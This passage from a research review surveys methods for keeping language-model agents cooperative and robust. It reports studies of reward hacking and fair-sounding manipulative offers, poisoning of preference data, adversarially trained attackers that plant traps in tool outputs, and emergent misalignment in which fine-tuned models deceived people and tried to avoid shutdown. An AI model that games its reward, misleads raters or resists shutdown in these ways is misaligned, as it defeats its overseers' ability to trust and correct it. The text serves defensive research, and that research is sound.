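The new opponents learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent because cooperation earned them the most. This is better evidence of low exploitability than a game against a constant defector, since the opponents were free to search for a way to exploit the agent. The result still sets only a lower limit on what an attacker could gain.

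### Which partners to include in training

When an agent is trained against varied partners, the kind of partner matters more for robustness than the number. Suppose an agent trained on its own payoff plays ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, and some of its partners use tit-for-tat while the rest always cooperate. The agent earns 30 points a game if it always cooperates, but if it always defects, it earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 50 against the others. Constant cooperation is therefore the better of these two policies only if at least 56% of the partners use tit-for-tat. Adding partners that always defect favours defection further, because the agent earns 10 by defecting against them and nothing by cooperating.

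A mix like this could teach the agent a conditional strategy, since it would do better still if it could tell the partners apart. But the agent might equally learn to identify partners who never retaliate and exploit them. Including unconditional cooperators therefore makes sense only if the reward includes a penalty for exploiting them, as Tennant and colleagues' does.

Past versions of the same agent provide limited variety as opponents. In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 111.4 points with these stored opponents and 82.7, the score for greedy play, without them, in separate tests of three runs each. However, when the researchers kept the stored opponents but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy in all three games. Past versions also share a starting model and a training history, so they can't substitute for a supplier's agent that behaves differently.

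### Rewarding help that changes the outcome

An interaction can also go well for reasons that have nothing to do with cooperation. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this in a game where helping is costly and easy to skip. Two agents each choose from their own list of options, whose values are visible, but one option in each list is secretly unsafe. Each agent can either collect a reward for answering an easy question or give up that reward and pay to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe. An agent that pays can then post a warning.

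A team in which both agents accept a penalty, warn each other and choose correctly scores 0.55. If both agents guess correctly without help, the team also succeeds but scores 1.0, because neither agent has taken a penalty and both have collected the easy reward.

Malenfant used an existing method, GEPA, to improve the agents' prompts, with this score as the reward. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which an agent paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The improved prompts worked because the unsafe option in this version of the game always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without a warning. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. A developer who looked only at the original score would have concluded that the agents had learned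 to cooperate perfectly.

His alternative, CREDIT, asks what would have happened without the help. It replays each game from the point where the agent paid, letting it take the easy reward instead, and gives credit for the difference:

$$\text{credit for helping} = R(\text{agent pays for information}) - \max_{a} R(\text{agent takes easy action } a).$$

Suppose each agent gave up the easy reward to warn the other, and the team scored 0.55. If one agent had taken the easy reward and its unwarned partner had then chosen the unsafe option, the team would have scored 0.20, so the warning raised the score by 0.35. If the partner would have chosen correctly anyway, the team would have scored 0.775 without the warning, so the warning would get no credit. CREDIT repeats this comparison in versions of the game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values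 can succeed in all of them. It counts only the worst result.

The method uses a four-stage curriculum that optimises the prompts first for getting the information, then for passing it on, then for using a warning, and finally for doing all three together. Like GEPA, CREDIT changes only the prompts, not the model's weights. The table shows results for three versions of the game, averaged over three optimised prompts for each model.

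| Model | Paid for information | Success, original pattern | Success, no pattern | Success, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 42% | 54% | 52% |
| Gemma 4B | 92% | 26% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 29% | 53% | 66% |

The two frontier models kept helping when the shortcut stopped working. The small models usually paid for the information but often failed to pass it on or use it, which a final score alone would not have shown.

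It is less clear that the credit itself produced these results. In the last stage, the credit was zero for Opus in all 32 validation cases for each prompt, and positive for Muse in at most six of the 32. The search stopped because the prompts had passed a lower threshold. The matched games and the separate stages are more likely to explain why these two models succeeded. With the reversed pattern, Opus also paid to help every time, although its help never changed the outcome. An agent that cannot see the pattern may be right to pay as a precaution, but the purchasing agent's owner would want to know how much this cost.

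Results in other games were mixed. With CREDIT, OLMo-7B's rate of efficient exchange in a game about wages and effort rose from 6% to 82%. In a game about a shared resource, its rate of efficient capacity use rose from 2% to 29%, but the team's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 59%. No partner tries to cheat in the main game, so it tests whether agents will help at a cost to themselves, but not whether they can avoid being exploited.

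Malenfant also measured how closely models follow their own incentives without any optimisation. He varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent that helped, while keeping the benefit to the team the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would have left it slightly worse off, and always helped when it would have been slightly better off. When helping would have left them worse off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still helped in 46% of cases and its Fable 5 in 98%, although both had correctly worked out which choice would earn them more reward. A model can therefore understand an incentive without acting on it, which leaves room for training to influence the choice.

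### Combining payoffs with human judgements

Payoffs and human judgements have complementary faults. A payoff reflects consequences that a rater never sees, but it is indifferent to how the agent obtained them. The opponent that lied about scissors got exactly what its reward asked for. A straightforward combination would be

$$R(\tau) = u(\tau) + \lambda\, r(\tau) - \xi\, n(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole interaction, $u$ is the agent's payoff, $r$ is the score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons of whole interactions, and $n$ counts breaches of a stated rule. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set how much each part matters. Advantage Alignment could use this reward without any change to its formula, because it needs only advantages, and a developer can calculate those from any reward.

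$\lambda$ has to make lies like the one in Trust-and-Split unprofitable. A player with scissors that lies to persuade its partner to claim nothing gets ten coins worth 1 point each, while the partner loses 100 points. A penalty of more than 10 points would make the lie unprofitable in that round. But the reward model would have to detect the lie, which GPT-OSS-120B did not, so raters should see both players' hands and payoffs as well as the messages.

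People could also help to set the rule. Tennant and colleagues chose a penalty of 3 points for defecting against a cooperator and no penalty for defecting in response to a defection. Raters could instead compare responses to a first short delivery, a third one, and one that followed a flood at the supplier's warehouse. A model fitted to their choices could replace the fixed penalty and might include some forgiveness. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining predefined moral rewards with learned reward models.

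*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tests a related combination, with a model as the judge. The reward is the payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma plus half of a moral reasoning score from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns the score, based partly on whether the reasoning supports the action and is consistent with a moral rule. Nobody has checked these scores against human moral judgements. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, defecting gains 1 point in a round, while well-written reasoning can add up to 2. A model could therefore do best by defecting and justifying it well, unless the judge marks such reasoning down.

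A weaker way to combine preference feedback with rewards for the whole interaction is to start from a preference-trained model. The KL penalty then keeps the agent close to behaviour that people approved of. Piche and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, but set the penalty's weight to only 0.001 in two games and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger weight might have slowed the drift to defection, but it would also have made it harder for the agent to learn anything new, including when to stop cooperating.

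Human judgement is most needed to decide whose payoffs count, because the agents of two petrol stations could learn to collude against drivers whether they are trained on the sum of their payoffs or with Advantage Alignment.

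## Adversaries in the prompt, the feedback data and the reward model

Letting people decide whose payoffs count helps only if their judgements reach the model undistorted and the model follows them under pressure. An adversary can interfere with the messages the model reads, the comparisons people make, or the reward model used in place of their judgements.

A rival firm might use the prompt to tell the purchasing agent that its honest supplier is about to go bankrupt and will keep any deposit. If the agent believes this and cancels an order it had agreed to, the rival has talked it out of cooperating. This example is hypothetical, but Hsing and colleagues trained agents to argue for defection and found that arguments can change what models do.

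The supplier that delivered 80 boxes and billed for 100 might corrupt the feedback data by getting some of its own staff hired as raters. They would always prefer replies in which the model pays the full bill, regardless of their instructions.

The third kind of attack, which researchers call reward hacking, comes from the agent itself as it learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. Suppose the agent's firm and a supplier save 1,000 dollars by sharing a van, and each did half the work of arranging it. The agent writes that, in the spirit of a fair and lasting partnership, it suggests 800 dollars for its own firm and 200 for the supplier, in line with their contributions. A reward model that has learned to associate such phrases with high ratings may score this above a plain offer of 500 each, and training will then make such proposals more common. Fair-sounding phrases can fool people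 as well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work by Wen and others in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

### Finding the answers that a reward model overrates

A developer can search for overrated answers before ordinary training finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to do this. Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

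1. Take the reward model under test, $R_1$, and a second reward model, $R_2$, fitted separately.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write answers that $R_1$ scores above its average for ordinary answers but $R_2$ scores very low.
3. Keep only the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
4. Pair each of these with a good ordinary answer, mark the ordinary one as preferred, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, and fit a new reward model from scratch.

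If an answer clears the threshold in step 2, the attacker's reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where both scores are standardised. With $\lambda = 10$, the reward is 21 for an answer with $R_1 = 1$ and $R_2 = -2$, but −18 for an answer with both scores at 2.

No person checks the new pairs. Bukharin and colleagues assume that large disagreements indicate poor quality, and they tested this using a strong reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement had almost no relation to quality on ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but on the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70.

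The attacks worked on three of the leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of pairs, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model in 83% and its 340-billion-parameter model in 79%. The attacks exposed crude flaws. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attack stopped working after two rounds of finding such answers and retraining.

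Bukharin and colleagues say in their introduction that training with the new reward models can run for three times as many steps without reward hacking. But in their detailed results on real preference data, the model improves on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The threefold figure comes from models with 8 billion parameters, scored by other models on 128 prompts. In a simulated setting, the best quality the model reached rose only a little. The method mainly gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls, and it uses about three times as much computation (672 GPU hours instead of 224).

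Later work supports the general idea. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that small Llama models trained with hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a model acting as judge preferred their answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train an auditor to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity, then reduce the reward for those answers. An auditor trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others. However, a model trained to game coding rewards became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

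None of these experiments tested cooperation. Adv-RM would catch the 800–200 split only if $R_2$ gave it a low score. If both reward models were trained on ratings from people who saw only the agent's message, both will probably overrate the split, and the attacker will get no reward for finding it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer could reduce it by training $R_2$ on judgements from people who also saw both firms' costs and payoffs.

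Adv-RM also treats unusual answers as bad ones. A reply that withholds payment from someone who cheated but offers them a way back may be rare in chat data, and two reward models could score it differently simply because it is rare. Adv-RM would then label the reply as the rejected answer and train the model against conditional cooperation.

### Can frequent feedback do the same job?

Some researchers doubt that RLHF needs a robust reward model, because developers can keep collecting judgements while the model trains. If the model finds an answer that the reward model overrates, it will soon give that answer often. Raters will then see it and mark it down, and the next reward model will score it lower. On this view, the reward model has to be right only about the answers the current model gives, and the KL penalty keeps the model from moving far between updates. These researchers think a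 fragile reward model means paying for more ratings but isn't dangerous. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix an assistant that writes high-scoring nonsense.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, accepts that new feedback helps but warns of a significant risk that the trained system will find flaws in the reward model faster than people can correct them, or will learn to trick those people. RLHF is especially vulnerable because it rewards the system for any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw. Making the system more capable may not solve the problem. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

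They see only a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, so they favour fault-tolerant methods, which would still work when one of the models is vulnerable.

Much of the dispute is about how far each correction generalises. A few hundred ratings might be enough if marking down one fair-sounding swindle leads the reward model to give low scores to all of them. But if raters have to see every variation separately, the model could keep finding new ones.

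*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a rough formula for what repeated feedback achieves. Let $d$ be the distance the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and let $k$ be the number of equal stages, each with a newly fitted reward model. The true quality of the answers is then

$$R(d) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\big),$$

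where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from experiments. At a given distance, each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, $\beta d \log 2$. Quality peaks at $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so four stages let the model move four times as far before more training makes it worse. But the formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, which means that each new reward model is as hard to game as the first. The formula also holds only up to some maximum number of stages.

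*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, although the gains had levelled off after the third round and some reward hacking remained. The most reliable approach was to keep all earlier ratings and restart from the SFT model each round. Models that were trained further after reward hacking had begun often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

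This is evidence for frequent feedback, but only if a developer who finds reward hacking returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again with the corrected reward model, instead of trying to repair the model that learned to hack the reward. The developer also cannot assume that the final reward model will work for the next product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by McKinney and others that a reward model updated alongside one model may not work well for training a completely new model.

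Wolf and colleagues used a language model with only 410 million parameters, and the human judge was simulated by a larger reward model that was always available and correct by definition. Real raters would easily notice missing punctuation, so frequent feedback should correct such flaws. The 800–200 split is harder to correct because a rater who doesn't know that both firms did half the work has no reason to mark it down, however often the developer asks. More frequent feedback would help with cooperation only if raters could see what each side contributed and received.

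### Feedback given in bad faith

Frequent feedback also gives dishonest raters more chances to influence the model, and they may need only a few. In the earlier example, ten comparisons in which a partner had just defected were enough to tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, because judges preferred defecting in return in eight of them. If a dishonest rater reverses three of those eight choices, the split is five to five and the comparisons no longer favour either strategy. Reversing six favours unconditional cooperation by the same factor of $e^{12}$ that had favoured tit-for-tat. With the 100 friendly histories included, that is 6 of 110 comparisons, or about 5% of the data.

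Defences against corrupted feedback usually assume an attack budget, a known limit on how much feedback the adversary can change. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the adversary can swap the preferred and rejected answers in up to $K$ of $N$ pairs, and the developer knows $K$ but not which pairs were swapped.

Their theory covers log-linear models, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and training learns only how to weight them. For pair $i$, let $v_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features. Swapping the pair changes its contribution to the DPO update by exactly $\beta v_i$, whatever the model has learned so far. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how much each swap could change the update, $s_i = \beta \lVert v_i \rVert$, without knowing whether anyone has made it. The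 simplest defence, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest values of $s_i$. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for any attack within the budget, the average update under Trim-K differs from the one on the full honest data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest value and $\delta$ is the largest value left after trimming. The first term limits the harm from deleting honest data, and the second limits the harm from swaps that survive. If the true number of swaps is greater than $K$, the guarantee no longer holds. If the developer sets $K$ too high, the method throws away good data.

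By the same reasoning, $K$ swaps can change the update of ordinary DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is smaller than the expression above, so the bound does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming may do much better in practice than its worst case, but only experiments can justify using it.

Those experiments used 160,000 comparisons of online posts and swapped 30% of them, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained model diverged from one trained on honest data. When the attacker swapped the pairs with the highest potential damage, which are exactly the pairs that trimming deletes, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose swaps to push the model towards a particular target, a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding trimming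 lowered it to 0.118.

Trimming could particularly harm cooperation. A reply that pays a cheat and one that withholds payment probably differ more than two polite answers to an ordinary question, so a comparison between them has high potential damage. Trim-K might therefore delete the few comparisons that teach a model when to stop cooperating. A developer would do better to set a separate budget for those comparisons and limit how many of them any one rater can judge, which would also give the developer a reason to believe the budget.

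Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead define the budget as the number of comparisons the adversary can flip. They study an agent that learns as comparisons arrive and is judged by its worst outcomes. If the adversary flips at most $C$ of $n$ comparisons, the agent's total shortfall grows roughly as $a\sqrt{n} + bC$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the problem. The average shortfall per comparison is $a/\sqrt{n} + bC/n$. The first term approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the second does not shrink if the adversary flips a constant share of the comparisons.

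The budget can also apply to each item separately. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, an undated draft, Yang, Lyu and colleagues have people make the same comparison many times and assume that the adversary can change only a limited number of the answers. They note that no method can work without some such limit. In a simulated grid world, their agent chose the best action 97.7% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended agent without an attack. This shows that the algorithm can work, but the settings they report imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour, more than any team of human raters could supply. The adversary changes about 1.4 million of them.

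*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that deals with several agents. It uses records of whole interactions, each with a separate preference for every agent, and an adversary can change a share $\epsilon$ of the records in any way. The method needs data that cover both an equilibrium and what happens when any one player departs from it, so records without a single betrayal would usually not be enough. With that coverage, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so four times as much corruption doubles the error.

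The error here is the Nash gap, the total the agents could gain if each changed its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has a gap of zero, while mutual cooperation has a gap of 4 because each player could gain 2 points by defecting. An algorithm could meet this guarantee perfectly and still produce two agents that always defect. The guarantee would protect cooperation only in a game where cooperating is an equilibrium, such as a repeated game with partners that retaliate, and even there the algorithm might settle on a different equilibrium.

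### Training an attacker and a defender together

Even with clean feedback and a sound reward model, an agent can still be attacked through the messages it receives in use. Developers can train a model on known attacks, but that collection does not change as the model improves. Several projects therefore train an attacker alongside the model, much as Piche and colleagues trained opponents to exploit a fixed agent in a game. Earlier projects mostly studied prompts that elicit harmful text. *AgentSafeEvo*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to agents that use tools.

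The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return, any of which may contain a trap. The defender then tries to do the task. A larger model gives the defender one point for acting safely and one for meeting the legitimate part of the request, and takes a point away for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score. Training gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary, because the defender learns little from a task that always has the same result.

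The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen defender. The first and third columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the second gives a harm score, so lower numbers are better.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentHarm | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.1 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| Against a fixed attacker | 31.0 | 30.0 | 38.6 |
| Against an attacker that also learns | 17.8 | 6.5 | 31.3 |

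On a fourth test, AgentDojo, the learning attacker made little difference (6.2% compared with 6.7%). The defender did better than before on two of three general tests of planning and tool use, so it had not become safe merely by refusing to act.

Joint training improved both the attacker and the defender. The final attacker, which was the strongest, succeeded in 92.6% of tasks against the untrained defender and 49.8% against the final defender. The attacker also improved against models it had never faced, with its success rate against GPT-5 rising from 12.3% to 22.5%.

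All of this concerns unsafe tool use. To apply it to cooperation, the developer would have to count an attack as successful when it makes the agent break an honest agreement or give in to a cheat. The model that assigns the points would also need the partner's record.

An attacker that gains whatever the purchasing agent loses has no reason to offer an honest trade, so if the agent trained only against such attackers, it could learn to distrust everyone. Wang and colleagues keep their agent from refusing everything by including as many harmless starting points as malicious ones and rewarding useful work. Training for cooperation would similarly need honest partners and a penalty for turning them away.

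### Rewarding one model for helping another

*The Alignment Waltz* replaces the contest with a game that both models can win. The method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One answers the user. The other judges whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly refuses a harmless request and, if so, suggests improvements. The first model then revises its answer.

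The answering model scores 1 if its answer is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the adviser's reward is the change in that score:

$$R_{\text{advice}} = R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{first answer}).$$

The adviser therefore gains a point for turning a bad answer into a good one and loses a point for the reverse. It gets this reward only if it also diagnosed the first answer correctly. Without that condition, its diagnoses became less accurate during training. Accuracy matters because the diagnosis determines whether the adviser gives advice, which it did on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

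On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The next table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests, and shows how much of the improvement came from the pairing.

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
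| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model with ordinary reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two untrained copies, one advising the other | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single model achieved most of the reduction in needless refusals. The trained adviser helped mainly against attacks, cutting unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%. These figures are not comparable with those for AgentSafeEvo, because nobody trained an attacker against the pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack now has to get past both models, which should make attacks harder, but an attacker trained against them might learn to do so.

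The two errors have close counterparts in cooperation, which are exploiting an honest supplier and giving in to a dishonest one. An adviser could read the purchasing agent's draft message and warn of either. A judge can often spot an unsafe answer from the request and the reply alone, but to judge a draft in a negotiation it would need the supplier's record and some idea of both sides' payoffs. The reward would also have to come later, because a revised answer is safe or unsafe immediately, whereas a decision to withhold payment may prove right only if the supplier delivers in full three orders later.

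In WaltzRL, the two models also serve the same operator and are trained toward the same result, so neither gains by exploiting the other. An adviser and a purchasing agent trained this way could work together perfectly to cheat a supplier, unless the reward for the final message also accounted for the supplier's interests.

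## Keeping cooperation through later training

After a purchasing agent has learned to trade fairly with honest suppliers and to stop paying cheats, its developer will go on training it to write better code, solve harder mathematics and close more profitable deals. The rewards for these tasks depend on results such as whether a program runs or how much money a deal made. They don't include a term for cooperation, so they do nothing to preserve it.

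It might seem that a reward that ignores cooperation would leave it alone, as it does in the exact solution of the RLHF objective. But that solution treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for algebra and for negotiation. Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-odds that the model cooperates in negotiation $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes answer $y'$ to a mathematics prompt $x'$ more likely changes those log-odds by roughly

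$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx \eta\, \nabla \ell(x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x'),$$

where each $\nabla$ lists how a quantity responds to each of the model's weights. Unless the product happens to be zero, the model becomes more or less cooperative as a side effect of learning mathematics, and the mathematics reward does not correct the change. A reward for profit can push towards defection directly, as Piche and colleagues found when they trained agents on their own payoffs.

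### Reasoning models that give less

Reasoning models are the obvious models to check for this side effect. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem at length before responding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares four such models with counterparts that answer directly. In its public goods game, four players each choose whether to keep 100 points or put them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among them. A contributor gets back only 50 of the 100 points it puts in. Each model made each decision 100 times, and the table gives the number of cooperative choices, first without and then with reasoning.

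| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

OpenAI's o1 also punished less often than GPT-4o. When one player took points from another, o1 gave up points to punish the taker in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. It seems to have become less likely to help in any way that required giving up points, rather than more hostile, although the results on punishment were mixed in the DeepSeek and Claude families.

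Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. A group that contributed everything would earn 4,000 points more than one that kept everything. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 more on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740 more. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o agents started at 95% cooperation and o1 agents at 20%, and the group's cooperation rate settled below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

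These comparisons leave it unclear how much of the drop in cooperation comes from training. Two of them keep the model's weights fixed and change only how much it reasons, and their results differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation hardly changed when Li and Shirado switched on its extended thinking, but GPT-4o's fell from 96% to 33% when they made it write out 15 reasoning steps. GPT-4o had generated the outline for those steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so the procedure may have introduced a selfish goal. The other three pairs differ in both training and reasoning, so they cannot show which one made the models less cooperative.

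Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. The four conventional models never free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer). Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview free-rode 51% of the time.

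As the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. But earnings fell, averaging 37.0 tokens a round at high effort, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run.

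These models are now several generations old, and at least one test of newer models found no contrast between the two kinds. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. All six defected throughout, with or without reasoning. However, *CoopEval* gave its agents selfish goals, so by defecting they were also following instructions, whereas Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal. The same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that paid for cooperation, or hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. Repeating the game also increased cooperation, but much less when partners changed.

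Other 2026 results show that strong reasoning does not always make a model selfish. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most rounds of Affonso's games, and Claude Fable 5 usually helped its teammate in Malenfant's experiment, even when this left it worse off. The developer's other choices evidently affect cooperation too. The stage-by-stage comparison in *Coopshift* remains the cleanest evidence that a training stage changes cooperation.

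### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training task. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. In some models, up to half of the answers to the test questions were misaligned.

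The effect depends on both the behaviour and what it implies about its author. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the same code no longer had this effect on the standard test questions.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, moved the experiment closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its dataset contains over a thousand short tasks, such as writing a poem, in which the assistant exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The tasks were harmless, but GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on them fantasised about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid shutdown. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because they used supervised fine-tuning on simple tasks rather than reinforcement learning on realistic ones.

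These experiments make it plausible that learning a few profitable tricks could make the purchasing agent less trustworthy everywhere, but they tested answers to questions, not play in social dilemmas. A model that praises a dictator in conversation might still play tit-for-tat, and a model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma need not be malicious. The experiments also don't explain why reasoning models free-ride, because training a model to get correct answers in mathematics is not training it on bad conduct.

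### Staying close, and mixing in good examples

One way to protect cooperation is to add a KL penalty to later training that discourages the model from diverging from its cooperative version. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in nine experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*. In each, the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French while giving dangerous advice, and the aim was for only the wanted trait to spread. The penalty did worst of the four existing methods they compared, even when they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment.

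A penalty on change holds back both traits, so this was a hard test for it. Preserving an existing tendency is a more natural use. But Riché and colleagues applied the penalty on neutral chat prompts, and an agent could respond to those as before while negotiating differently. To preserve cooperation, the developer would need to apply the penalty on negotiations with both honest partners and cheats.

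Developers can instead mix examples of good behaviour into the later training. In a comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, reported in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this was the most effective defence during training. The examples that worked best were those a well-behaved model would be likely to write but a misaligned one would not.

Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model's misaligned behaviour conditional on prompts that resemble the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string prompts was still 22%.

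They produced the same effect with recipes by putting poison only in the fish dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format, about ten times the rate without that format but still very low. Dubiński and colleagues recount a less encouraging result from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues used RLHF on chat-like prompts to train models that had learned to exploit their rewards. Misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

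None of these experiments mixed in cooperative play, but they suggest which cooperative examples a developer should use. If the profitable deals look like purchase orders and the cooperative examples look like friendly chat, the agent may learn to be fair in chat and ruthless in purchase orders. The cooperative examples should therefore include purchase orders with the same format and kinds of supplier as the profitable deals.

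### Inoculation prompting

In the methods so far, the developer adds something to counteract the bad examples. With inoculation prompting, the developer instead changes the prompts that precede those examples to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. The developer removes this request after training, hoping the model has learned to behave that way only when asked.

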